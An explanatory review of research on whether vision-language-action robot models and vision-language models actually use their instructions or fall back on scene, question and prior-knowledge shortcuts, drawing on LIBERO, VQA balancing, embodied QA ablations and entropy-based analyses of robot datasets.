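# Do multimodal agents follow user instructions or fall back on visual habits?

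## What vision-language-action models are and how they are tested

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes one or more camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pick up the cup on the left", and outputs the robot's movements. Most scenes allow several tasks, and the instruction specifies which one the person wants. The best VLAs now succeed in well over 90% of trials on a widely used simulated benchmark, yet some make surprisingly little use of the instruction.

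In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) put three identical white cups on a table and trained a real robot arm with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups. They then requested each cup ten times. When asked for the middle cup, the arm picked it up nine times. It also picked up the middle cup eight times when asked for the left cup and seven times when asked for the right.

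The training data was deliberately lopsided, and ten trials per instruction is not many. Lopsided data also does not always produce this failure. In another scene, with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta on the table, the same training recipe produced an arm that went for the requested can in 29 of 30 trials. The cans may have been easier to tell apart because they look different and have different names, while the cups differ only in position, but the experiment does not isolate that explanation.

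### From image and instruction to movement

Google's RT-2, from July 2023, was the first model to be called a VLA. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains that Google sent the model a picture from the robot's camera along with a question, such as what the robot should do to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift. The model output a string of numbers that set the gripper's next position, its angle and how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, and Google sent the same question again with a new picture, repeating this dozens of times for one task. The robot moved the can to a photo of Swift, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. The model had learned her name and face from web data and the arm movements from robot data, and people hope VLAs will combine the two in this way.

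Later models keep the loop but change its parts. *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic design that several others share. An image encoder cuts each camera picture into patches and turns every patch into a token, which is a list of numbers that the network can process. The words of the instruction become tokens of the same kind. Both go into a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text, produces text, and has already learned from large amounts of web data. The designers add an "action expert" to the VLM, a smaller set of weights that handles the robot's joint positions and movements. Attention, a kind of weighted averaging between tokens, lets image and instruction tokens draw on each other and lets action tokens draw on both.

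Images take up most of the input. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) introduced OpenVLA-OFT, which turns each camera view into 256 tokens, while an instruction is typically a few dozen. The words may still have a strong influence, since a network can give a single token a great deal of weight.

VLAs learn mainly by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images, the joint positions and the movements, and each recording carries an instruction as its label. For RT-2, Google's staff did this more than 130,000 times over 17 months. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi_{0.5}$*, write the training objective as

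$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim \mathcal{D}}\; \log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, $a_{t:t+H}$ is the demonstrator's next stretch of movement, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the learned rule (with weights $\theta$) that turns observation and instruction into movement. Training adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated movements as probable as possible. The instruction is an input to this formula, but no term measures whether the policy uses it. When the images alone are enough to predict the next movement, a policy that ignores $\ell$ can score just as well.

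Most current VLAs predict a short chunk of movement at a time. π0 predicts 50 steps at once, and the robot carries out the first 16 or 25 of them, depending on its type, before the cameras take new images and the model plans again. Those steps take 0.8 or 0.5 seconds, respectively. The instruction stays the same at every replan, but it matters more at some than at others. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to scoop a named ingredient into a bowl. The arm must first grasp the spoon whatever the ingredient is, and the instruction only affects where the arm moves after that. The training objective averages over all time steps, so the few at which the instruction is decisive can make up a small part of the total.

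π0 and its successor π0.5 produce each chunk by flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated chunk $A$ with random noise $\varepsilon$, as $A^{\tau}=\tau A+(1-\tau)\varepsilon$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $v$, the direction $A-\varepsilon$ in which the mixture moves as $\tau$ goes from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean chunk). (The π0 paper prints this difference the other way round, which does not fit its own sampling rule.) At run time the model starts from fresh noise and takes ten small steps of size $\delta=0.1$:

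$$A^{\tau+\delta}=A^{\tau}+\delta\, v_{\theta}(A^{\tau},o,\ell)$$

The starting noise does not depend on the instruction. As *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, the instruction can therefore change the movement only by changing $v$.

### The models that recur

A handful of models turn up again and again in research on instruction following:

- OpenVLA-OFT has 7 billion parameters and predicts a whole chunk in one pass as plain numbers, without flow matching. Kim and colleagues themselves saw that policies on a two-armed robot could latch on to visual cues at the expense of the instruction.
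- π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion parameters and the VLM-plus-action-expert design described above.
- π0.5 builds on π0 with a much broader training mix, including web images, other robots and people's step-by-step verbal directions. In its original form it first writes out a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then predicts movements for that subtask.
- GR00T N1 is a 2.2-billion-parameter model for humanoid robots. According to *GR00T N1* (2025), a VLM passes its output to a separate module that generates the movements by diffusion, a close relative of flow matching.
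- SmolVLA is a small open model that *SmolVLA* (2025) presents as an affordable alternative. Its VLM has about 500 million parameters, according to *SmolVLA-MoE* (2026), a later extension.

World-action models are a newer family that predicts what the robot will observe next as well as how it should move. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) writes a VLA as $\hat a=f(o,\ell)$, where the model computes a movement $\hat a$ from an observation $o$ and an instruction $\ell$. It writes a world-action model as $(\hat o,\hat a)=f(o,\ell)$, where $\hat o$ is the predicted observation. Some of these models generate the future images and the movements together, while others generate the images first and then infer which movements would produce them. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) also includes designs that use video prediction only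 as an additional training task. The instruction enters both formulas in the same way, so the extra prediction does not by itself guarantee that the instruction affects the movement.

### LIBERO

Much of the evidence about VLAs comes from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm handles household objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced it in *LIBERO* (2023) to study lifelong learning, meaning how a robot learns new tasks without losing old ones. They did not design it to test whether robots follow instructions. Each task comes with an instruction, 50 demonstrations that people recorded by remote control, and a goal condition that the simulator can check, such as whether the bowl is on the plate. A trial succeeds when the condition becomes true. Researchers usually fine-tune a VLA (train it further) on these demonstrations and then test it on the same tasks.

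VLA papers normally report results on four suites of ten tasks each. The sample instructions here come from the list in *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025).

| Suite | What the robot does | What changes between tasks | Sample instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Puts one of two identical black bowls on a plate | The layout, and where the wanted bowl stands | Put the bowl next to the ramekin on the plate |
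| Object | Puts a grocery item in a basket | The item | Put the ketchup in the basket |
| Goal | Various things with one fixed set of objects | Only the goal | Turn on the stove |
| Long | Longer tasks, typically two in a row | Scene, objects and goals | Put one mug on the left plate and another on the right |

Goal differs from the other three suites because all ten of its tasks share one scene. The stove, cabinet, bowl and wine bottle stand in the same places whether the robot has to open a drawer or put the bottle on the rack, so the scene doesn't show which task the tester wants. In the other suites, the scene nearly determines the task. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT keeps more than four fifths of its usual success in those suites, but its success rate in Goal is 10%.

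Even Goal requires less language understanding than it seems to, because the policy only has to tell ten familiar sentences apart. Liu and colleagues found that policies given an encoding of the full task description did no better than policies given an encoding of only a task ID. Those networks were much smaller than today's VLAs, so the finding does not carry over directly, but it is consistent with a benchmark in which a number is enough to pick one task out of ten.

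Kim and colleagues report that OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97.1% of trials on average across the four suites. This is good evidence that the arm can carry out the forty tasks, but weak evidence about how it would respond to other instructions in the same scenes. To test that, researchers have since built counterfactual benchmarks, which pair a familiar scene with a different but feasible instruction.

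### What a failed trial can hide

Suppose the instruction is to pick up the mustard, and at the end of the trial the mustard is still on the table. At least four things could have gone wrong:

- The network did not use the instruction. The arm would have moved the same way after any other request.
- The network used the instruction but misunderstood it, and connected the words to the wrong thing.
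- The network connected the words to the right kind of thing but did not find that object in the current image.
- The arm went to the mustard and the movement failed, for instance because the bottle slipped.

Task success is the share of trials that end in the required state, so it scores all four failures as zero. Fang and colleagues' breakdown of their real-robot trials shows how much detail this leaves out. Besides the cups, they used a scene with a roll of tape, a mustard bottle and a can of Pringles. The arm had 20 demonstrations of picking up the tape and one for each of the other two objects.

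| Request (10 trials each) | Arm went to the requested object | Successful pick-ups of that object | Arm went elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left cup | 2 | 1 | 8 (all to the middle cup) |
| Mustard | 6 | 3 | 4 (3 to the tape, 1 to the Pringles) |
| Pringles | 8 | 2 | 2 (both to the mustard) |

The success rates of 10%, 30% and 20% reflect different problems. With the Pringles, the arm usually went to the right object and then failed to pick it up, so more practice at grasping cans would probably help. With the cups, grasping was hardly the problem, since the arm picked up the wrong cup eight times out of eight. In two trials, the arm was asked for the Pringles but went to the mustard. The trained habit does not explain this, because the trained object was the tape. The network may have misread the word or failed to find the can, but the table does not show which.

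A second measure, the reach rate, helps with part of this. It is the share of trials in which the gripper first closes on, or first touches, the requested object, whether or not the robot finishes the task. Zhang and colleagues look at where the gripper first closes, while Fang and colleagues count contact with the requested object and call the result the grounding rate. Either version separates fumbled movements from other causes of failure, but a low reach rate still has three possible explanations.

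To tell those apart, an experimenter has to change one thing and hold the others fixed. If the words change and the movement stays the same, the network is probably not using the words. The cup trials allow a rough version of this comparison. The arm never went to the right cup when asked for the left, or to the left cup when asked for the right, so a simple mix-up of left and right is unlikely. It went to the left cup twice when asked for it, and to the right cup three times when asked for it. These numbers are small, but the instruction seems to have had some influence, though usually too little to overcome the arm's tendency to go to the middle cup.

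Researchers distinguish two habits that can produce such errors. In a scene shortcut, the robot does the task usually demonstrated in a scene, whatever the instruction says. In an instruction shortcut, the robot uses the instruction to recall a trained location or movement, without finding the named object in the current image. The cup trials look mostly like a scene shortcut. Zhang and colleagues found both habits among six VLAs. In the original LIBERO scenes, an instruction shortcut doesn't lower the success rate, because the object is where it was in the demonstrations. A scene shortcut lowers the success rate in these scenes very little outside the Goal suite.

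## Question-answering models that answer from expectation instead of input

In the mid-2010s, researchers found that visual question answering (VQA) models, which give short answers to questions about images, could score well while making little use of the image. Robots that ignore their instructions have the same problem, except that they neglect the language input instead of the visual one. The counterfactual benchmarks for robots follow the idea behind one of the remedies for VQA, the balanced dataset.

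### Answering without looking

The leading VQA dataset of the time had about 204,000 photos and 614,000 human-written questions about them. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed that the answers were often predictable from a question's first few words. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", always answering "yes" without reading the rest of the question scored 87%. "Yes" was correct so often partly because the question writers could see the photo as they wrote, and people rarely ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless it does.

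A network that received only the question scored 48% on this dataset. The winner of the 2016 VQA competition, which also received the image, scored 60%, so much of the accuracy that looked like image understanding could be achieved without the image.

Making every answer equally common across the dataset would not have solved this. A model could still learn that questions beginning "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" 98% of the time, while "Is the man standing" usually goes with "no". The answer has to vary for each question, so Goyal and colleagues collected a second photo for as many questions as they could:

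1. They took a photo, a question and its answer from the dataset, for example a woman playing tennis and "What is the woman doing?"
2. A neural network found the 24 most similar photos in the collection.
3. A worker picked one of the 24 for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. In the example, the new photo must also show a woman, and she must be doing something else.
4. Ten other workers answered the question for the new photo, and their most common answer became the correct one.

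The result was VQA v2, which has about 1.1 million combinations of image and question. A model that receives only the question has to give the same answer for both photos in a pair, so it gets at least one wrong because the correct answers differ.

The balance is imperfect. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable photo among the 24, sometimes because the alternative is rare. For example, it is hard to find a photo in which the answer to "What color is the banana?" is not "yellow". In about 9% of cases, the ten new answers agreed with the old one.

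Even so, the change showed that the models were relying on expectation. The competition winner's accuracy fell from 60% to 54% when Goyal and colleagues trained it on the old data and tested it on the balanced data. Training on the full balanced dataset raised its accuracy to 59%, but that dataset is twice as large as the old one. With a balanced training set the size of the old one, it reached only 56%.

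Scoring whole pairs revealed more. Another model, trained on the old data, answered 50% of the balanced questions correctly, but it got both photos right in only 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer to both in 59.9%. After training on balanced data, it got both right in 17.7% of pairs and gave the same answer to both in 49.4%. The model had learned to use the image more, but in about half the pairs its answer still didn't change with the photo.

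VQA v2 also had similar answers in its training and test questions, so a habit learned in training still helped on the test. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed that advantage by dividing the data differently, creating the VQA-CP ("changing priors") datasets. They grouped questions by their opening words and correct answer, so "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" were in the same group if both answers were "white". Each group went entirely into training or entirely into the test, while nearly all the words in the test questions still appeared in training. In one of the datasets, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

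On the VQA-CP version of VQA v2, the question-only network fell from 43% to 16%, and the 2016 competition winner fell from 60% to 36%. This is a harsh test because it penalizes a habit that would normally help. The winner's lead over the question-only network grew slightly, from 17 points to 20, so the image did influence its answers, but often not enough to overcome the usual answer from training.

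### Removing one input at a time

Similar problems soon appeared in tasks where an agent has to move around. In Embodied Question Answering (EQA), an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house, receives a question such as "What color is the car?", and has to find the car before answering. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) compared such agents with programs that never saw the house. One program looked up the question, or the most similar one, in the training data and returned its most common answer. All but 6 of the 933 test questions had also appeared in training. The program was right 48% of the time. The best navigating agent scored 54% when it started 10 steps from the object, but 44% when it started 50 steps away.

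Answer accuracy can hide differences in navigation. In *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019), the blindfold baseline had the best answer accuracy of all the methods compared but navigated only at random, while the other agents were much better at reaching the object.

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, argued that researchers should remove each input in turn, instead of testing only the one they suspect. They replaced either the images or the language with zeros and left the rest of the network unchanged. Their navigating agents still received their own previous move and a list of the moves available. These are the results in buildings or rooms that the agents had not seen in training:

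| Task | Full model | Images removed | Language removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a written route through a home (Matterport), success | 19.6% | 22.1% | 16.6% |
| Go to a kitchen object named in a question (THOR-Nav), success | 18.1% | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Approach the object in an EQA question, distance left | 4.17 m | 4.64 m | 4.11 m |
| Answer an EQA question, accuracy | 64.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Answer an IQUAD question, accuracy | 88.3% | 41.7% | 43.5% |

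The two EQA rows use the same kind of questions but show opposite biases. The question alone was enough to get almost half the answers right. Removing the question didn't hurt navigation, and the agent ended up 6 cm closer to the target. That difference is tiny, but a network that needed the question should have done much worse without it. The navigation result resembles OpenVLA-OFT's success without instructions in most of LIBERO.

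IQUAD shows that better data can prevent both shortcuts. It randomizes the arrangement of objects in each room, so neither the question nor the room alone helps much in predicting the answer. With either input missing, accuracy fell to about 41.7%, the score for always giving the most common answer.

The Matterport row needs more caution because the agents in the table saw only the correct route during training. When Thomason and colleagues let the agents follow their own choices in training and learn from where they ended up, the full model succeeded on 21.8% of routes in unseen homes, compared with 13.9% without images and 13.3% without language. The benefit of both inputs therefore depended on the training procedure as well as the dataset.

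### When text and image disagree

Modern VLMs are far more capable than these networks, but contradictory inputs still show which input influences them more. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten VLMs from 2024 an image, a question and a short description that pointed to a wrong answer. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors. The researchers then selected the questions that a model answered differently from the image alone than from the text alone, and checked which answer it gave when it had both.

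On everyday photos paired with false descriptions, seven of the ten models followed the description more often than the image. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a small open model, did so 86% of the time, and its accuracy dropped from 79% without the description to 29% with it. The strongest commercial models followed the image more often. GPT-4o followed the false text 27% of the time and Claude Sonnet 10%.

The preference also changed with the task, so a single number can't describe how much a model relies on text. Claude Haiku followed the false text 83% of the time on everyday photos but only 6% of the time when identifying a website's brand from a screenshot and misleading page code. GPT-4o followed it 27% of the time on photos and 49% of the time on visual mathematics problems.

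Input order matters too. In Phi3.5, one of the models Deng and colleagues examined, putting the text before the image strengthened the preference for text. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) likewise warns that apparent reliance on text can partly be an effect of position when every prompt uses the same order.

Telling a model which input to use has little effect. Changing the prompt from "focus on the text" to "focus on the image" reduced Qwen2-VL-7B's average preference for text only slightly, from 16.8% to 14.2%. Without extra training, VLMs also respond inconsistently when instructed to ignore the image.

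In these tests the text was a description, while a robot's user gives a command. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes an experiment closer to that situation. Six newer VLMs received two harmless but incompatible instructions, one as ordinary text and the other as words in an image. When either instruction came alone, the models nearly always followed it, so they could read both. When given both, all six followed the ordinary text more often than the words in the image, by a ratio that ranged from about 2 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 300 to 1 for Kimi-K2.6.

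Such results could mean that a VLM gives text too much weight. They could also mean that the text simply provided stronger evidence. A passage that says the sky is gray states the answer outright, whereas a model has to work out the color from a photo. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, found a way to separate these explanations. They modeled the choice between the text's answer and the image's answer as

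$$s=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0$$

Here $s$ is the logarithm of the odds in favor of the text's answer, so it is positive when the model favors that answer and negative when it favors the image's. $\pi_0$ is the model's preference when it has only the question. $e_T$ and $e_V$ are how much the passage alone and the image alone shift that preference, usually in opposite directions. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ measure how much of each shift remains when the model has both inputs. If $\beta_T$ is larger than $\beta_V$, the model favors text more than the strength of the evidence explains.

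To estimate the weights, the researchers blurred the images by different amounts or replaced words in the passages with random ones. They fitted the formula to cases with at most one damaged input, then used it to predict cases where both were damaged. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three of the four VLMs and 69% in the fourth. It predicted much better than a rule in which the model follows whichever input makes it more confident.

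With undamaged inputs, the text supplied on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image. Two of the models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, gave the image more weight than the text. For photos of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5's text evidence was 2.88 times as strong as its image evidence, and it gave the text 0.675 times as much weight as the image. The product is 1.94, so the text still had almost twice the image's influence. For scanned documents, the product is 1.44 × 0.661 ≈ 0.95, which puts the image slightly ahead. Consistent with these results, Qwen3.5 leaned toward the text on scenes and toward the image on documents.

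The main experiments used small open models, and the formula describes only choices between two given answers, not a VLM's free-form output. Still, the results show that a model can follow the text most of the time even if it gives the image more weight.

### When the image contradicts what the model already knows

Even without misleading text, a VLM may answer from stored knowledge instead of the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on altered images of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe or a chicken with a third leg. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, only 17% of their answers were correct, and 76% matched the familiar version.

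Instructions to double-check, or to rely only on details in the image, again barely improved the models' accuracy. Removing the background helped much more, raising accuracy from 17% to 38% and cutting the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%. This suggests that the surroundings help trigger the usual answer, much as a familiar table might trigger a robot's usual task. The bias also appeared when the models had no prior knowledge of an object. In grids of dots or tally marks that the researchers invented, the models were right about the one irregular cell only 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers fitted the pattern of the cells around it.

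Vo and colleagues saw similar results with GPT-5 and Grok-4, but all of these models are from 2025 and have newer successors. VLMs are also generally weak at counting, so not every error is due to stored knowledge. The share of answers that match the familiar version is more direct evidence of answering from stored knowledge than the error rate is.

In other tests, models answer from the image rather than from stored knowledge. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) used realistic pictures of things in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry. The models' predictions reflected the usual color early in the network's computation, but shifted to the color in the picture by the end. One possible reason for the difference is that blue covers the whole strawberry, while an extra stripe is a small detail that the model has to count.

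A vision-language model (VLM) can encode an object's color and still answer from expectation. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a VLM is shown a picture of a blue banana and answers "yellow". The ten VLMs they tested represented the visual evidence as strongly when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly.

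Models can answer from expectation even when the image doesn't conflict with it, and benchmark scores don't reveal this. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports that blurring the part of an image that a question is about left the answer unchanged in 40% to 97% of cases on tests of perception. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred images step by step across twelve benchmarks. Many answers stayed the same at every level of blur and still counted as correct. Some of these questions may need only a rough impression of the image, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored it. But models can still earn credit on current benchmarks without using the details of an image, as they could on earlier ones.

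### How training decides which input matters

There is little evidence that VLMs generally underweight text. They often follow text that contradicts the image, including instructions. Two of the four models that Barua and colleagues measured give text less weight than images, but text usually supplies enough evidence to make up for that. When a VLA ignores its instruction, it probably hasn't inherited a general weakness in using text from its VLM. Its training on robot data is a more likely cause.

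*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that question-answering VLMs neglect the image, VLAs neglect the instruction, and speech models neglect the voice in favor of the transcript. This fits most of the evidence as a description of common tendencies, but "neglect the image" is too strong for models that give images more weight than text. The review attributes all three failures to how models combine their inputs.

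The training data helps explain why the failures differ. As with robot policies, training rewards the right output regardless of which input it came from. In the early VQA data, the first few words of a question often predicted the answer, so a model could lower its error without learning much from the image. In EQA, the question predicted the answer but apparently gave the navigating network little information about where to go. Models can also learn to ignore an input late in training. According to the review, video models stop using the video during reinforcement learning unless a penalty is in place before the shortcut forms.

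Deng and colleagues offer a related explanation for VLMs, which learn from far more text-only examples than examples with images. If $N$ is the number of text-only examples and $M$ the number with images, their upper bound on the error for image-and-text data contains the term

$$\frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ is a measure of cross-modal error. For text-only data, the factor is $M/(N+M)$ instead. When $N$ is much larger than $M$, the first factor is close to 1 and the second close to 0, so the bound allows larger errors when images are involved. An upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so it doesn't prove that this imbalance caused the preference for text.

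Their fine-tuning experiment is more direct evidence that training data can change the preference. They trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on just 1,000 additional examples, some with correct descriptions, some with false or irrelevant ones, and some with none. Its accuracy with false text rose from 29% to 71%. Accuracy without any description fell by 2 points, and accuracy with a correct description fell from 92% to 88%, so the model had become somewhat less likely to use correct text.

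In robot demonstrations, the scene often predicts the movement, so a balanced pair for a robot needs two instructions that require different movements in the same scene.

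## Why robot demonstrations can make the instruction redundant

Operators usually record robot demonstrations one task at a time, setting up a scene and repeating the task, often dozens of times, before moving on to another scene and task. This saves work, but it lets a policy identify the task from the image alone. If a cabinet appears only in demonstrations labeled "open the cabinet", the label adds no information once the cabinet is in view.

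### How much an instruction can add

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use Bayes' rule to make this precise. If $v$ is what the cameras show, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the movement, the ideal policy is

$$\pi(a\mid v,\ell)=p(a\mid v)\times\frac{p(\ell\mid a,v)}{p(\ell\mid v)}$$

Here $p(a\mid v)$ is the prior, the probability of each movement in this scene before anyone gives an instruction. The fraction is the factor by which the instruction raises or lowers that probability.

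Suppose half the demonstrations in a scene show the robot picking up the left cup and half show it picking up the right. The probability of the instruction "pick up the left cup" is 0.5 given only the scene, and 1 given the scene and a movement toward the left cup. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a factor of 2, so the instruction raises the probability of that movement from 0.5 to 1. For a movement toward the right cup, the factor is 0, so the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.

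Suppose every demonstration in the scene is of the left cup. The instruction has a probability of 1 whether or not we condition on the movement, so the factor is 1 and $\pi(a\mid v,\ell)=p(a\mid v)$. On this data, a policy that uses the instruction and a policy that ignores it make the same predictions.

Most scenes fall somewhere in between. The average amount that the instruction can contribute is the conditional mutual information between instruction and movement, which has an upper limit:

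$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

$H$ stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. $H(\ell\mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction given only the scene. Seeing the movement as well reduces it to $H(\ell\mid a,v)$, and the mutual information is the size of that reduction. Because $H(\ell\mid a,v)$ cannot be negative, the instruction can provide at most $H(\ell\mid v)$ bits of additional information about the movement. The mutual information is also the most that using the instruction can raise a policy's average log-probability, which the training objective maximizes.

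Take a scene with 100 demonstrations, 98 of one task and 2 of another. The uncertainty about the task is

$$-0.98\log_2 0.98-0.02\log_2 0.02\approx 0.14\ \text{bits}$$

The instruction would carry 1 bit of information if the demonstrations were split evenly between the two tasks. A policy that ignores language and always does the common task fits 98 of the 100 demonstrations, compared with 50 under an even split. In Fang and colleagues' three-cup experiment, the instruction carries about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1.58, and a policy that always goes for the middle cup fits 20 of the 22 demonstrations.

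Even these figures overstate how often the instruction matters, because once the demonstrator's arm is moving toward the correct cup, the image shows which cup the person wants.

The bound describes the data, not the network, so Lian and colleagues go too far in concluding that low entropy prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction. When scene and instruction always agree, some other factor must determine which of the two a policy learns to use.

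The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* reports a controlled test in which robot policies received an instruction for a different task from the one they would normally do. In a scene where only the instruction had identified the task during training, one policy design did the requested task in 97% of trials, compared with 0% in scenes where the layout had identified the task. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene scored 98% and 0%, so one network can depend on the instruction in some scenes and not in others.

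π0.5 did the newly requested task in 28% of the same episodes and completed neither task in 42%, which leaves 30% in which it did the usual one. Redundant words had thus lost all their influence in one design and only part of it in the other. The opposite can happen to a visual cue. The experimenters added a visual tag that identified the task in every training frame, and the policy never learned to use it, because the language input already fitted the data.

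### Scene entropy

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, turn the idea into a measurement for a whole dataset, which they call scene entropy:

$$H_{\text{scene}}=\sum_s p(s)\,h_s,\qquad h_s=\sum_t p(t\mid s)\log_2\frac{1}{p(t\mid s)}$$

Here, $s$ is a starting scene, $t$ is a task, $p(s)$ is the share of demonstrations that start from scene $s$, $p(t\mid s)$ is the share of those that show task $t$, and $h_s$ is the uncertainty about the task within scene $s$. Rewordings of an instruction count as the same task, since they don't change what the robot should do. Small random shifts in the objects' positions don't count as new scenes. If every task has equally many demonstrations, a scene with $K_s$ of the $K$ tasks contributes $(K_s/K)\log_2 K_s$.

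RoboFollow is a simulated benchmark that Guo and colleagues built to have high scene entropy. Its 75 training tasks fall into six groups that share a starting scene, with 16, 16, 16, 16, 7 and 4 tasks. (The paper's main text lists a fifth group of 16, but then the total would not be 75.) Since $\log_2 16=4$ and $\log_2 4=2$, the result is

$$\frac{64\times 4+7\times\log_2 7+4\times 2}{75}\approx 3.782\ \text{bits}$$

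In LIBERO, $H(\ell\mid v)$, the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known, averages 0.880 bits across the four suites. Spatial and Object have 0 bits, Long has 0.200 and Goal has 3.322, so Goal accounts for 94% of the total. Goal's value is $\log_2 10$ because all ten of its tasks share one scene. Long's value is what results when two of its ten tasks start from the same scene. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) also attributes LIBERO policies' weak instruction following to an extremely small $H(\ell\mid v)$ in the training data.

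Given these numbers, a policy without an instruction should succeed in about 10% of trials in Goal, because it can do no better than guess one of ten tasks. In Spatial and Object, it could in principle still succeed every time, but in practice it may do worse. A scene entropy of 0 only means that the scene contains enough information to identify the task, and the network still has to distinguish, say, two arrangements of the same bowls.

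### Fragmented datasets

Scene entropy counts the tasks that share a starting scene. A related problem arises when a training set combines recordings from many laboratories, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot episodes, and found little visual variety within each part and almost no overlap between parts. The background or camera angle can therefore show which laboratory an image came from, which narrows down the task.

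When asked in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, three policies trained on this collection all consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead. The spoon task comes from one part of the collection, and the Coke can task occurs only in another part.

Xing and colleagues analyze a simple case with two datasets that have no tasks and no camera angles in common. Let $u$ be the task and $c$ the camera angle, and assume the two are independent within each dataset. Knowing either one reveals which dataset an episode belongs to, so they share exactly 1 bit of information. As a proportion of the total uncertainty about both, this is

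$$\frac{2I(u;c)}{H(u)+H(c)}=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of task and camera angle within the two datasets. If each dataset has one task and one angle, $C$ is 0 and the ratio is 1, so the angle determines the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four angles in each, $C$ is 8 and the ratio falls to one third. The camera angle still gives away 1 bit, but the policy needs another 2 bits to identify the task.

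The researchers tested this by pairing camera angles with object positions in LIBERO's Spatial suite and then swapping the pairings. Policies trained on narrow, widely separated sets of angles relied entirely on the angle and never succeeded after the swap. More variety within each set, or less distance between the sets, reduced this reliance and eventually let the policies succeed. But variety helped only when it was independent of the task. When the researchers increased the number of angles from two to ten and gave each task its own angle, the success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, fell to zero.

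They also fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with two objects, each filmed from a different angle. When they swapped the angles, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials and scored 0.6 on a human-judged scale of shortcut use, where 0 means none. They then added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both angles. Success rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to 0, even though the training data still showed each original object from only one angle. The experiment is small and the second policy also had more data, but the change is large and in the predicted direction.

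Fragmentation means that either the images or the instruction can help identify which dataset an episode came from, so it doesn't explain why policies rely more on the images. Xing and colleagues suggest that they do so because the images vary more. Images from different laboratories look very different, while the instructions are similar, mostly requests to pick up, place, open or close something. Networks tend to learn simple, high-variance patterns first. The researchers support this explanation with an analysis of linear models, so it remains a hypothesis for large VLAs.

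### Token counts and lost abilities

Fang and colleagues propose that the few language tokens may also have too little influence among so many image tokens. This could make the instruction harder to learn from, but it can't be the main explanation. The number of tokens is about the same in every LIBERO suite, yet π0.5 succeeds in 98% of Goal trials, where it has to use the instruction. Token counts also can't easily explain the policy that scored 98% in one kind of scene and 0% in another.

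Robot training may also damage the underlying VLM's knowledge. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenVLA, the predecessor of OpenVLA-OFT, with the VLM it came from. OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the board that showed a named color, shape or symbol. Given the same scene, the VLM had to identify whether that board was on the left, in the center or on the right.

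| What the board showed | Original VLM | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 69% | 69% |
| Odd or even number | 45% | 43% |
| Laundry symbol | 37% | 30% |
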